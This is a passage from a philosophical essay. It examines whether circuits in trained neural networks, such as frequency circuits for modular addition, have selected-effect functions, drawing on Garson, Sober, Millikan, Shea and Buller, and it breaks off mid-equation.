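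Frequencies may not compete for the error. In one experiment, Kunin and colleagues trained 18 units to do modular addition on numbers encoded with three waves of different sizes. The network learned the largest wave first and the smallest last, and each unit specialized in one frequency. Because the average product of waves with different frequencies is zero, each group of units could then reduce its own part of the error independently.

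If the 18 units were divided evenly among the three frequencies, 45 of the 153 possible pairs would share a frequency, and linkage would be about 0.29. If the members are instead the three frequencies, none of the three pairs interacts and linkage is 0. A researcher could therefore reach different conclusions about the same network depending on whether they count units or frequencies as its members.

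*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to longer sequences of operations, including ones whose order matters, such as rotating and reflecting a triangle. The networks again learned one component at a time. The encoding of the operations determined the order in which the networks learned the components, so one component could be learned first without having held back any other.

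### A race without interference

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) call a similar process a lottery ticket mechanism in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained a network with 512 hidden units to add numbers modulo 23, for which there are 11 frequencies. Each unit began with a random mixture of all 11 and ended with almost only one.

For each frequency in a unit, they followed its strength in the incoming weights, α, and in the outgoing weights, β. They also followed the mismatch between the positions of the two waves, D. In a simplified version of the network with very small starting weights, the strengths change approximately as follows, where *p* is the number of numbers on the clock:

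- dα/dt = 2*p*αβ cos D
- dβ/dt = *p*α² cos D

A frequency grows faster if it is already strong and its two waves are well aligned. Faster growth also helps align the waves. If all the frequencies in a unit start equally strong, the one with the smallest mismatch between its waves almost always comes to dominate.

He and colleagues say that the frequencies "compete within each neuron", but neither equation contains any other frequency. They also describe the early dynamics as fully decoupled, with no interaction between frequencies. One frequency can therefore outgrow the others without slowing them, and it would have grown just as fast alone.

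Linkage among the 11 frequencies in a unit is therefore 0 at this stage. Garson would not count them as a population, for the same reason that he does not count synapses that would change in the same way if each were in a different person's brain. Bourrat could still call the process selection, as he does in his example of well-fed bacteria.

The frequencies may affect one another later. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained the network on three-quarters of the possible sums and used strong weight decay. The network first memorized those sums, while the leading frequencies were still mixed with weaker ones. Weight decay then removed much of this mixture, and the network began to answer new sums correctly. This resembles the path model with weight decay, in which a strong path indirectly causes a weak one to fade. But He and colleagues did not test whether the weaker frequencies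 would have lasted without the leading ones.

A frequency that loses in one unit can win in another. All 11 frequencies were present in He and colleagues' trained network, so none had died out in the network as a whole.

Parts that do the same job in different ways can also compete on how fast they learn. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) studies networks in which gates switch pathways on and off. To connect several inputs to several outputs, such a network can use a separate pathway for each connection or a shared pathway for many of them. The shared pathway trains on more of the examples, so it learns faster and comes to dominate the solution. It also lets the network handle connections missing from its training.

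This happened when the starting weights were small. Networks with large starting weights did equally well on the connections they were trained on, but they did not learn a shared solution and could not handle new connections. The pathways here have overlapping jobs, so what one learns reduces the error left for another to correct. This makes them much better candidates for competitors than frequencies that are learned independently.

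### Circles that last and circles that fade

The most detailed experiments on this kind of competition come from Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*. They suggested that the circles in a network learning modular addition are like species competing for limited resources.

Ding and colleagues trained networks to add numbers modulo 59. Each network represented every number by an embedding, a list of 128 adjustable values that started out random. The embeddings of the two numbers fed into two hidden layers of 100 units each. They trained each network for 30,000 steps on 80 percent of the sums and tested it on the rest.

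They measured how strongly each of the 29 circles was present in the embeddings, and called this its signal. All 29 signals were roughly similar at the start. By the end, three to five were strong and the others had fallen almost to zero.

To find out what made a circle survive, they trained the network 50 times from each of ten sets of starting embeddings, varying the other starting weights and the choice of training sums. Circles with stronger initial signals survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85 between initial signal and survival rate. Circles whose signals grew faster, or shrank less, in the first few steps also survived more often. A simple classifier that used both measures told survivors from the rest with 83.8 percent accuracy.

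A correlation could arise because something else about the embeddings affected both signal and survival. Ding and colleagues therefore changed the initial signal of one circle directly. When they made it much stronger than the others, the circle survived nearly every time. When they made it much weaker, it rarely survived. This is good evidence that a circle's initial signal affects its own survival. (Whether such a head start amounts to selection for what the circle does is a separate question.)

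It is weaker evidence for premise 3, which requires circles to affect one another. A more relevant experiment gave two circles strong signals and all the others almost none. The stronger of the two always survived, and the weaker one survived more often as its signal approached the stronger one's. This makes sense if the network has room for several circles, but it is not what happens when two axons compete for one muscle fiber.

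#### What the circles might compete for

Ding and colleagues treat the size of the embedding as the total resource. Consistent with this, more circles survived when they increased it from 16 values per number to 128. But each circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, so all 29 circles need only 58 dimensions. The standard embedding has 128, so the circles that disappeared from it did not disappear for lack of dimensions.

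Weight decay is a better explanation. Without it, all the circles survived, but the network failed on new sums. As Ding and colleagues increased weight decay, the number of surviving circles gradually fell. Their standard settings were a weight decay of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01, so each step removed 0.5 percent of every weight. At that rate, a weight whose loss gradient was zero would shrink to half its size in about 140 steps.

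Such a weight would fade even if it had no rival. After about 1,000 steps, the slopes for the embeddings were negligible and weight decay was the main cause of change. The successful circles may have used up the error that would otherwise have sustained the others, as in the path model, or the unsuccessful circles may have been too weak to last in any case. Measuring how the signals change cannot show which explanation is right.

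#### Cooperation among survivors

The surviving circles also depended on one another. When Ding and colleagues left only one circle, the network could not do modular addition. With two circles the error was still considerable, and with three it was almost zero.

Garson allows the members of a population to help one another, so cooperation does not count against premise 3. But it changes what the circles compete for. If several circles together can do what none can do alone, one circle's success may make some of the others more useful, rather than only leaving them less error to remove.

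#### A simpler equation than the ecological one

Ding and colleagues also tried to describe the circles with equations from ecology. The Lotka–Volterra equations describe how the sizes of two populations change when one preys on the other. The prey, x, and the predators, y, change as follows:

- dx/dt = αx − βxy
- dy/dt = δxy − γy

The xy terms represent encounters, which become more common when there are more of both animals. Ding and colleagues fitted a version with similar terms for every pair of circles. It closely matched the measured rates of change, but it had so many adjustable terms that its errors built up rapidly when they used it to predict a whole training run.

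They then removed the terms for encounters. In the simpler equation, xᵢ is the signal of circle *i*:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ

This linear equation described the first 1,000 steps well, even when the fitting method set most of the coefficients aᵢⱼ to zero. Some of the remaining coefficients suggested that circles helped each other, and others suggested that they competed.

The result supports the idea that some circles influence others, but it gives little support to the comparison with ecology. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, predators cannot reduce the number of prey once none are left, but in the linear equation, one circle has the same effect on a second whether the second is strong or almost gone. Ding and colleagues note that a linear equation is not very surprising here, because very wide networks can train in a nearly linear way.

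A linear equation also makes it partly a matter of choice whether the parts interact. Suppose two circles follow these rules:

- dx/dt = −x − 0.5y
- dy/dt = −y − 0.5x

Each circle makes the other shrink faster. But their sum shrinks at a rate of 1.5 times itself and their difference at a rate of 0.5 times itself, so the sum and the difference do not affect each other. It makes sense to track the circles, because the network uses them to add numbers. Still, this evidence of interaction depends on choosing to track the circles instead of their sum and difference.

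The fitted coefficients also suggest that linkage is low. With 29 circles there are 406 possible pairs, so at least 204 would have to interact for linkage to exceed 0.5. Ding and colleagues do not calculate linkage, but they describe the coefficients as extremely sparse. The coefficients are only a rough guide, because the fitting method tends to leave out weak or redundant effects and because they describe patterns in the training runs, not the results of changing one circle and watching another.

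### A model with selection built in

*Pruning as Evolution* describes competition among the units of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network has 768 hidden units. Each has a "population mass", p, which starts at 1 and multiplies the unit's weights. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts the weights, and a separate step then changes the masses using the replicator equation from evolutionary theory:

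dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ × (fitness of unit *i* − average fitness)

Each unit's fitness counts toward the average in proportion to its mass. A unit gains mass if its fitness is above the average and loses mass if it is below. Every unit contributes to the average, so each one affects all the others, and linkage is 1.

This follows from the equation that the researchers added. Ordinary gradient descent has no separate step that compares each unit with the average. The model shows that engineers can add a selection process to training, but not that training already contains one.

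Its definition of fitness is also a poor measure of how useful a unit is. Apart from a small penalty on mass, fitness is the absolute value of the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's mass. Suppose increasing one unit's mass would reduce the loss at a rate of 0.3, and increasing another's would raise it at the same rate. The two units have the same fitness, although one should grow and the other should shrink.

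No unit died out during training either. After 20 passes through the data, every mass was still above 0.6. The researchers themselves then removed the units with the lowest masses. Accuracy fell from 98.1 percent to 95.5 percent when they removed 35 percent of the units, and to about 88 percent when they removed half. Many of the removed units still contributed to accuracy, so calling their removal "extinction" is misleading. The experiment used only one random starting point.

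### Linkage in different groups of parts

The table compares the linkage of several groups. The figures for units that share a frequency are based on an even split, and those for He and colleagues' frequencies apply only to early training in their simplified model.

| Group | Interacting pairs | Possible pairs | Linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parallel paths with the same job | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Units A, B and C in the picture example | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
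| 18 units in three frequency groups | 45 | 153 | 0.29 |
| Three frequencies in the same network | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 11 frequencies within one unit, early in training | 0 | 55 | 0 |
| 768 units in *Pruning as Evolution* | 294,528 | 294,528 | 1 |

Garson faced a similar problem with the brain and chose the synapses that compete for one target as his population. The equivalent in a neural network would be a group of parts that can reduce the same portion of the error.

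On this view, two circuits that detect fur could belong to one population, because each leaves less for the other to do. A circuit that detects fur and one that detects wheels would usually belong to different populations, even in the same network. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for parts with overlapping jobs, but not for all of a network's circuits taken together.

This is a reasonable way to draw the boundary, but it means the premise holds only when the parts are doing similar things. Two units may have little in common at the start, compete as they learn similar patterns, and stop competing when one learns something else. The rivals are much clearer for an axon at a muscle fiber, where they are the other axons connected to that fiber.

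### Removing the winner

Turney and Lichtman destroyed one of two competing axons. The equivalent experiment in a neural network would be to train it until some circles were clearly winning, set one of them to zero, and continue training. If a fading circle then recovered, but kept fading in an identical network that still had the winner, the winner had been suppressing it.

Ding and colleagues ran a related experiment but removed circles before training instead of after one had begun to win. They first trained a network normally to find which circles would be strongest. They then went back to the same starting embeddings, removed all but one or two circles, and trained the network again.

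| Circles left at the start | Result after training |
|---|---|
| The one that had been strongest | Others returned, for a total of four |
| The two that had been strongest | The network solved the task with only these two |
| One or two chosen at random | At least three circles were present |

The first two results are the best evidence from these experiments that one circle's growth depends on the others. When only the strongest circle was present, it could not do the task well, and other circles grew. When the two strongest were present, they reduced the error almost to zero, and no others became established. Whether a missing circle appeared seems to have depended on how much error the existing circles left, as the path model suggests.

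But the circles that appeared had started at zero. In the path model, a path with a depth of 2 or more and a strength of exactly zero can never grow, because its growth depends on its existing strength. In Ding and colleagues' network, however, the later layers could create a circle in the embeddings where there was none. This is closer to neural construction than to the recovery of a weakened rival.

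Parts of a trained network can also make up for damage without further training. Yavuz describes two earlier findings in language models. In one, "backup" attention heads took over when researchers disabled the heads that normally did a job. In the other, known as the Hydra effect, later layers compensated for the loss of earlier ones. These parts responded immediately, so they must already have been able to do the work. The findings are evidence that a network can keep several parts with similar abilities, but not that one part suppressed another's growth during training.

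A better test would remove a winning circle partway through training, while its possible rivals were weak but not yet gone. It would also need a control with a similar amount of damage elsewhere in the network, since any increase in error might cause several circles to grow. Repeating the test for each of the 29 circles and recording which of the other 28 changed would cover all 406 pairs and measure linkage directly.

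## Is a circuit kept because of what it does?

According to premise 4, subnetworks that survive training do so because of what they do. Each one has many properties and effects, most of which had nothing to do with its survival. Testing the premise requires a way to identify the ones that contributed to the subnetwork's survival.

### Selection of and selection for

Sober explained the difference with a child's toy, a closed cylinder containing balls and several shelves with holes in them. The holes get smaller toward the bottom, so when a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, reach the lowest level. *From Toys to Games* (Luque 2016) describes this as selection of green balls, but selection for small size.

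*On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes Sober's test, which is to imagine separating the two properties, size and color. A large green ball would not have reached the bottom, but a small ball of another color would have. Researchers can sometimes carry out this test on a neural network because they can rerun its training, whereas biologists can rarely rerun evolution with one trait changed.

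Selection doesn't have to eliminate anything, so the toy is misleading in that it selects only by holding some balls back. Luque imagines ten healthy birds arriving on an island with plenty of food. One couple digests food twice as fast as the others, which leaves more time for breeding. All the birds have offspring, but this couple's genes spread faster, so fast digestion is selected for even though nothing has died out. In the same way, a weak path in a network can grow during training but still shrink relative to a stronger one.

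Survival can also be due to luck, as in drift. Luque notes that drift is stronger in small populations, and that selection plays no role when drift removes variety. If a circuit outlasted its rivals only through drift, premise 4 would be false for that circuit.

### What a ticket does before it works

A winning ticket seems to fail premise 4 because its advantage at initialization is that it will train well, and it may not do anything useful yet. By contrast, an antibody binds to its antigen before the body makes more of the antibody. Applying a supermask to an untrained network leaves a subnetwork that already works, but only once the mask has removed the other weights.

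Some philosophers think a potential effect is enough to give a trait a function. On Bence Nanay's account, which Hundertmark (2023) discusses in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. But an effect that has never happened cannot explain why a thing is there, and Garson's definition requires an activity that actually contributed to the thing's retention.

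Gradient descent cannot favor a ticket for its future success either, because each update uses only the current slope of the loss. However, that slope does reflect what a part is doing now. Suppose a part outputs h, the network multiplies this by a weight w and adds the result to the other parts' outputs, and r is the correct output minus the network's output. If the loss is ½r², gradient descent moves w in the direction of r × h. Removing the part would change the loss by:

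loss without the part − loss with it = rwh + ½(wh)²

When an update moves w away from zero, w and rh have the same sign, so both terms are positive. Gradient descent therefore strengthens this kind of weight only when removing the part would make the network worse. This also holds for averages over many examples.

The earlier model of two parallel paths started with path strengths of 0.010 and 0.005 and a loss of about 0.485. Removing the stronger path would have raised the loss by 0.0099, and removing the weaker one by 0.0049. These effects are tiny but present from the first step, and repeated updates can build on them, much as repeated rounds of selection improve an antibody that at first binds weakly.

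This answers the objection for parts that already help a little. It doesn't cover a weight that starts at zero or changes sign, or a unit that learns to respond to something new. A ticket might train well mainly because its parts change easily in these ways. In that case, its eventual effect wouldn't explain why it survived early on.

It could still explain why the ticket lasted after that. Garson says that, on the traditional theory, functions are effects that selection favored recently. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly, but flight is now a function of many feathers. Similarly, a circuit that began to detect fur halfway through training could gain that function if detecting fur kept it strong afterwards.

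The idea that a circuit is kept because of what it does is more plausible when training includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each step, so the circuit needs continual renewal. Without weight decay, a finished circuit might last simply because nothing was weakening it. He and colleagues used a weight decay of 2 when they trained a network that first memorized sums and then learned to answer new ones. At their usual learning rate of 0.0001, each step removes 0.02 percent of a weight, so a weight that received no other updates would shrink to 14 percent of its size in 10,000 steps.

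### Head starts

When several parts could do the same job, training often keeps the one with the largest starting value. The 29 circles in Ding and colleagues' networks are an example. Because 59 is prime, multiplying every number by 2 and starting again after 58 turns the circle of frequency 2 into the circle of frequency 1, and correct sums stay correct. Other multipliers can turn any circle into any other, so no circle is inherently better for addition. Still, circles with stronger initial signals survived more often.

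Chance may have decided between equally useful circles. In that case, random initialization made one circle larger, and it kept its lead. Alternatively, the larger circle may have done more useful work from the beginning and won for that reason.

He and colleagues' equations support the second reading for the frequencies in their simplified network. Because each unit squares its input, a frequency's average support for the correct answer is proportional to α²β cos D, where α and β are its incoming and outgoing strengths and D is the mismatch between its waves. The slope of this quantity is 2αβ cos D with respect to α and α² cos D with respect to β. Apart from a constant, these are the growth rates that He and colleagues derived. Each strength therefore grows in proportion to how much increasing it would add to the frequency's support for the correct answer.

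The table shows four imaginary frequencies, with α and β equal at the start.

| Frequency | Starting strength | Mismatch | Support for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0° | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 60° | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 60° | 13.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 120° | −13.5 |

Frequencies 3 and 4 are equally large, but frequency 4 counts against the correct answer. It shrinks at first, though training also turns its waves toward alignment. If only size mattered, the two frequencies would do equally well.

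He and colleagues tested many combinations of starting size and mismatch, training each for the same number of steps. Frequencies that started larger ended larger, but so did those that started with a smaller mismatch. This experiment is close to Sober's test because it varies mismatch separately from size, and the result suggests selection for helping produce the right answer, not just for being large.

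The frequency still got its good start by luck, but that doesn't count against it having a function. Mutations also happen by chance, but a hare that is fast because of one still escapes foxes because it is fast. Similarly, Garson's account of synapses requires that one synapse lasted because it was more active, whatever made it more active.

It is harder to tell whether Ding and colleagues' circles are kept because of what they do. A circle in the embeddings is useful only if the later layers can use it, and those layers also start out random. When an embedding has at least as many values as there are numbers on the clock, then for any frequency, some weighted sums of its random values already form a perfect circle. Ding and colleagues froze such embeddings and trained only the later layers. The networks did much better on new addition problems when the embeddings had more than 59 values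 than when they had slightly fewer.

A strong initial signal might therefore make a circle easier to use later without making it useful yet. Circles survived more often when Ding and colleagues enlarged their signal, but this doesn't show whether the stronger signal made them useful immediately or only easier to use later. Survival also depended on luck elsewhere in the network, since the same embeddings could produce different survivors when the other starting weights and the training sums changed.

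Garson's theory supports the second reading when weights that start larger also have larger useful effects. Under his theory, a weight has no function if it is large only because it started large and never changed.

A third possibility is a true tie, where two paths start equally strong and do equally well, and the random order of the training examples makes one of them win. The winner did not beat its rival because of what it did, but it may have outlasted other parts that did nothing useful, and this could give it a function. Similarly, if one of two equally good versions of a heart gene disappears by drift, the remaining hearts still have the function of pumping blood. The path's effect explains why the network has a path that does this job, but not why it has this path instead of its equal.

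### One circuit for modular addition

He and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 23, and about 46 of its 512 units specialize in each frequency. The units with frequency 1 form a circuit. If this circuit has a function, that function should meet Garson's three requirements.

This circuit in effect turns numbers into angles and adds them. A full circle divided by 23 is about 15.65°, so 3 becomes 47° and 5 becomes 78°. The total, 125°, is the angle for 8. For inputs x and y, the circuit's support for a possible answer j is proportional to:

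cos²(ω(x − y)/2) × cos(ω(x + y − j))

Here ω is 15.65°. The second factor is greatest when j is the correct answer. Each unit's output also contains unwanted terms, but these cancel when the positions of the units' waves are evenly spread.

#### Function, side effect and leftover weights

The first factor has a side effect. When He and colleagues added up all 11 frequencies in an idealized version of the network, the total also had smaller peaks at twice each input. For 3 + 5, the relative scores are:

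| Possible answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 8 (correct) | 10.5 |
| 6 (twice 3) | 4.75 |
| 10 (twice 5) | 4.75 |
| Any other number | −1 |

Supporting 8 reduces the loss, so it can explain why training kept the circuit. Supporting 6 and 10 is not part of the circuit's function, because it lowers the probability the network assigns to the right answer, and training kept the circuit despite this effect.

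Weights that persist by chance are harder to identify from the finished network. Without weight decay, a weight that never affects the loss keeps its starting value. If training uses weight decay, a weight that is still large after a long run probably affected the loss in a way that offset the decay.

A circuit might once have done something other than what the network now needs. In the network that He and colleagues studied, any extra frequencies left over from when it was memorizing sums would be like vestigial organs, which once had a function but whose recent effects don't explain why they are still there.

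#### Why the circuit is there

The circuit's effect on the loss explains why frequency 1 grew in these units and, in training with weight decay, why it did not fade. It does not explain everything about the circuit. A unit's starting weights help explain why it specialized in frequency 1 instead of frequency 7, and gradient descent built the close match between its incoming and outgoing waves. The effect on the loss still explains enough to count as the circuit's function, since natural selection also leaves much about an organ to be explained by its development.

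#### When the circuit malfunctions

Suppose someone damages the circuit by shifting its outgoing waves. A 60° shift halves the circuit's support for the correct answer, a 90° shift removes it, and a 180° shift makes the circuit count against the correct answer. The damage doesn't change the circuit's history, so the circuit has malfunctioned.

A circuit can fail on some inputs without malfunctioning. If two inputs differ by 11 or 12, the first factor in the formula is less than 0.005, so the frequency 1 circuit contributes almost nothing. The same was true throughout the training that kept the circuit, and circuits with other frequencies make up for the missing contribution.

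He and colleagues also replaced the fixed function that each unit applies to its weighted sum, keeping the weights the same. During training, this function turned negative sums into zero. When they replaced it with one that squares the sum, the network was still 100 percent accurate. When they used the sum unchanged, accuracy fell to 4.1 percent, about what guessing would achieve. If the circuit consists only of its weights, it failed because of something outside it, like a healthy heart in an animal that has lost its blood.

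Unfamiliar inputs raise a similar question. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, imagine a rat in a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. A synapse that makes the rat eat red things survives, and a rival that makes it eat blue things disappears. If the rat later meets something red and inedible, the usual version of their theory implies that the synapse's activity misrepresents the object as food. Neander would say the synapse has correctly detected something red.

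Similarly, a fur detector that responds to a shaggy carpet isn't broken, though whether the response is a mistake depends on whether the detector's function is to detect fur or a certain texture. A network that memorized its training sums and gets new ones wrong hasn't malfunctioned either, because its parts survived by fitting the training sums and still fit them.

### How specific is the function?

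The frequency 1 circuit combines angles, which helps the network predict the correct answer and so lowers the loss. Any of these effects might be the circuit's function. Philosophers have a similar problem with frogs, which snap at small, dark, moving things. These are usually flies, and flies are food, so it is unclear whether the function of the frog's visual system is to detect flies, food, or anything small, dark and moving.

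Sober's test seems to support the most general answer, that the circuit's function is to lower the loss. Training would have kept the circuit if it had lowered the loss in some way other than combining angles, but not if it had combined angles without lowering the loss. But this reasoning would give every circuit the same function.

The philosophers Goode and Griffiths noticed the same problem with polar bears' coats. The test seems to imply that there was selection for a coat that increased fitness, but not for a warm coat. They think this is absurd, and that the mistake is comparing properties at different levels. It is like asking whether a machine that accepts only red balls selects for being red or for being colored.

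Artiga replies that the cases differ because a coat can be warm without increasing fitness, whereas a ball cannot be red without being colored. Similarly, a circuit could combine angles without lowering the loss, for instance if the task were multiplication. But Artiga thinks philosophers misuse Sober's test when they use it to decide exactly what a frog's brain represents, so the test may not settle the matter for circuits either.

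The most useful description of this circuit's function distinguishes it from other circuits. Training keeps any useful part because it lowers the loss, just as evolution keeps any useful organ because it contributes to survival and reproduction. Predicting the answer takes several circuits together, since Ding and colleagues found that one circle alone could not do it. This circuit's own contribution is to support the correct answer by combining angles at frequency 1, and damaging the circuit stops that contribution.

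Goode and Griffiths accept that several descriptions can be correct and that different sciences need different ones. Artiga objects that what a frog represents would then depend on the interests of the person describing it. This objection is weaker against the claim that a circuit has some function, because all three descriptions refer to the same chain of causes.

### The same weights by chance

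If functions depend on history, two identical networks can differ in what functions their circuits have. Suppose random initialization happened to produce exactly the 23,552 weights of He and colleagues' trained network. If each weight were a 16-bit number and every value were equally likely, the chance would be one in 2³⁷⁶⁸³². The duplicate would add correctly without any training.

It resembles Swampman, an imaginary creature Donald Davidson described in 1987 that forms by pure chance and is identical to Davidson down to the last atom. Hundertmark regards Swampman as the most threatening objection to the usual historical form of teleosemantics, the view that mental representation depends on biological function. That form implies that Swampman's brain represents nothing, although it works just like Davidson's.

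Garson's theory similarly implies that the duplicate's circuits have no etiological functions, although they have the same causal-role functions as the originals. Shifting the outgoing waves of the duplicate's frequency 1 circuit by 90° would therefore change the network without making any part of it malfunction. Copying the trained weights to another computer is different, because what the original circuits did in training helps to explain why the copies exist.

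One possible objection is that the two networks should not be treated differently if no test of their present behavior could tell them apart. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* describes David Papineau's reply that a theory of this kind has to fit only the actual world. Similarly, imagining a different substance that behaves exactly like water does not refute the claim that water is H₂O. The essay also supports the historical view with an example in which particles of gas somewhere in the universe briefly spell out "1+1=2" by chance. If present structure is enough for meaning, this pattern means something, but a historical theory can treat it as a coincidence.

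Nanay's account could be adapted to give the duplicate's circuits functions, because they would help the network if they worked. Hundertmark objects that what a thing would do depends on the conditions. If only actual conditions count, a thing can lose its function whenever they become unfavorable. If standard conditions count instead, something has to make them standard, and history is the most plausible candidate.

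An experiment in which He and colleagues replaced a network's activation function illustrates the difficulty. The trained weights fail when each unit outputs its summed input unchanged, but they would work with the original function. That function is standard for the trained network because the network trained with it, whereas the duplicate has no training history to make any function standard.

The duplicate's circuits could gain functions later. If engineers kept training the duplicate with He and colleagues' weight decay, a circuit still strong after many thousands of steps would be there partly because it had kept reducing the loss.

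## Functions that do not depend on selection among subnetworks

The subnetwork argument applies to some circuits at most. If training built a circuit from parts that used to do something else, or strengthened it without weakening any rival, at least one premise is false for that circuit. The circuit could still have an etiological function, which might come from the procedure that trained it, from learning itself, or from selection of something larger, such as the network's behavior or the whole network.

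### Functions that a product gets from its producer

A chameleon on a background that no chameleon has met before may take on a skin pattern that has never existed before. Nothing selected this pattern, yet it seems to have the function of hiding the chameleon.

In Millikan's explanation, the parts of a chameleon's skin that rearrange its pigment have the function of producing whatever color matches the chameleon's background. Millikan calls this a relational function, because the product must stand in a certain relation to something else. When the chameleon sits on a green leaf, the function of these parts is, for the moment, to produce green. The green pattern then has the derived proper function of hiding the chameleon from predators.

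Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, states the conditions precisely. An item has the derived function of producing an effect, F₂, if:

- its producer has two functions, F₁ and F₂;
- the producer performs F₂ by first performing F₁;
- the producer made the item in roughly the way that it normally performs F₁.

For the chameleon, F₁ is making a matching pattern and F₂ is hiding the animal. The word "roughly" allows for badly made products. A pattern that matches poorly still has the function of hiding the chameleon, but fails to do so.

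An item can have a derived function without a history of selection of its own, so even a circuit that training built from nothing could have one. Garson and Papineau apply the idea to a similar case in the brain. A dog that often hears a bell before it is fed forms a connection between the neurons for the bell and those for food. The connection forms because the neurons fire together, regardless of what it then does, so it doesn't get a function from selection. But this kind of learning has the evolved function of recording regularities in the animal's surroundings, and the connection can derive a function from that.

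Garson accepts that derived functions exist but prefers not to rely on them when selection within the brain can explain a function directly. One reason is that his account is simpler, since it needs only one source of functions and Millikan's needs two. Another is that it may be unclear which mechanism a structure gets its function from. For example, the brain area for reading might be the product of a mechanism for recognizing shapes, for communicating, or for tracking correlations of any kind, and each would give it a different function.

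Roloff answers the complaint about simplicity by arguing that derived functions are not an addition to the theory. If the pigment rearrangers have the function of matching the background, and the background is green, then "they should produce green" describes the same function in more detail. Garson's theory needs such descriptions too, because some of the things that outlast their rivals will have relational functions. This is a good reply, but it doesn't help to identify the right mechanism.

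### Can a training procedure pass functions on?

Roloff notes that a producer can pass on a function only if it has one. Natural selection did not give gradient descent a function, but people make many things with relational functions, including Roloff's examples of cameras and blood pressure gauges. A camera's function is to produce a picture of whatever is in front of it, and a training procedure's function is plausibly to produce weights that suit whatever data the engineers supply. Engineers also reuse procedures that work well and abandon others, so training procedures may have the history of copying and selection that Millikan requires.

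Suppose F₁ is reducing the error on the training pictures and F₂ is recognizing dogs in new pictures. A fur-detecting circuit made in this way has the derived function of helping to recognize dogs. It may also have the function of detecting fur, depending on how specifically one describes what the procedure is for. If the procedure is for building detectors of whatever features distinguish the classes, the training pictures make fur the relevant feature, much as the leaf makes green the relevant color.

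Garson's worry about choosing the mechanism also applies here. In the earlier example, a circuit detects grass because most of the dogs in the training pictures are standing on it. The circuit is a good product if the procedure's function is to fit the training pictures, but a poor one if its function is to build a dog recognizer. Millikan could say that the procedure has both functions, since it builds dog recognizers by fitting pictures, and that the circuit serves the first well and the second badly.

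A more basic limitation is that a derived function does not depend on anything the circuit did, so the circuit, like a new trackpad, would have its function from the start. Derived functions can therefore explain how a circuit could malfunction, but they explain only in general terms why it is there. Here they also come from human purposes, so a trained circuit's function is more like a trackpad's than a heart's.

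### Learning from feedback

Nicholas Shea proposed a theory in 2018 that does not require learning to be a form of selection. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes it as relaxing many of the evolutionary commitments of earlier theories. Shea holds, roughly, that producing an outcome is a system's task if the system does so reliably in varied circumstances, and if having done so in the past helps explain why it still tends to. Natural selection can provide this explanation, but so can learning from feedback.

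Suppose a child learns to throw a ball into a bucket by adjusting each throw to correct for the size and direction of the last miss. On Shea's view, getting the ball into the bucket can be the task that the child's throwing skill performs, because feedback about where the ball landed shaped the skill. This can be true even if the child never had several competing ways of throwing, one of which outlasted the others.

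Gradient descent is more like this kind of learning than like antibody selection. If Shea is right, the difficulties with premises 1 to 3 matter much less, because a network can acquire a task even if training built all its circuits.

However, the task belongs to the whole system. A network that sorts pictures would have the task of sorting them, and its fur detector would contribute to that task. This contribution is a causal-role function of the kind Cummins describes, although the capacity to sort pictures has a history. To show that the fur detector has an etiological function of its own, one must also argue that feedback kept that circuit because it detected fur. This is premise 4 without the requirement that the circuit had rivals.

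### Buller's theory and the return of the leaking hose

In 1998, David Buller also proposed a theory that does not require rivals, which he called the weak etiological theory to distinguish it from the usual selected-effects theory. On the weak theory, a trait has a function if it had an effect that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and this helped the trait to be passed on. It doesn't matter whether any of the ancestors lacked the trait.

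For example, suppose every member of a species has always had identical eyelids that keep out dust. Selection never favored these eyelids over others, because there were no others. Buller would still say that their function is to keep out dust, since the animals survived partly because their eyelids did this.

Applied to networks, this idea would make premise 3 unnecessary. Under weight decay, a circuit may stay strong only because it keeps reducing the loss. Its effect on the loss would then explain why it persists, whether or not its success weakened anything else.

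But Buller's theory can omit rivals partly because it requires inheritance, which excludes Boorse's leaking hose. Garson excludes the hose by requiring rivals instead. An ordinary training run does not copy circuits, so a version of Buller's theory that covered them would require neither inheritance nor rivals. It would be close to Wright's original formula and would again give the leak the function of knocking out scientists.

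Garson makes a similar criticism of Papineau and Peter Godfrey-Smith, who suggested that learned structures gain functions when the brain reinforces or maintains them because of their consequences. Garson argues that nearly every synapse might have a function on this view, unless it also requires the brain to strengthen those structures over others.

Shea's emphasis on feedback suggests a way to exclude the leaking hose. The leak lasted because it prevented repairs, and no process checked whether its effects met any standard. In training, the computer compares the network's answers with the right ones, and the same process that strengthens a useful circuit would weaken it if it made the answers worse. A theory of function could require this kind of correction instead of rivals or copies. It would exclude a synapse that grew stronger merely through use, but include a circuit that gradient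 descent built and then maintained.

This is probably the best way to give functions to circuits that had no competitors. But it is not Garson's theory, and its supporters would have to explain why correction matters, apart from giving the right result in these examples.

### Selection of behaviors

Competition may also occur above the level of circuits. In Garson's example, drug-taking displaces other habits even if every synaptic change is Hebbian. More generally, trial-and-error learning can strengthen one behavior at the expense of another.

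Garson and Papineau describe a likely mechanism for this in the brain. When an action brings an unexpected reward, neurons in the midbrain release dopamine, which strengthens the synapses involved in the action. According to the leading hypothesis, the dopamine signals the difference between the reward and what the animal expected, so a fully expected reward has little effect.

Reinforcement learning in artificial networks makes a similar comparison. Suppose a model chooses among several actions, and action *i* has a score sᵢ. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

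pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If each action's score grows at the rate of its reward, rᵢ, then the action's probability changes as follows:

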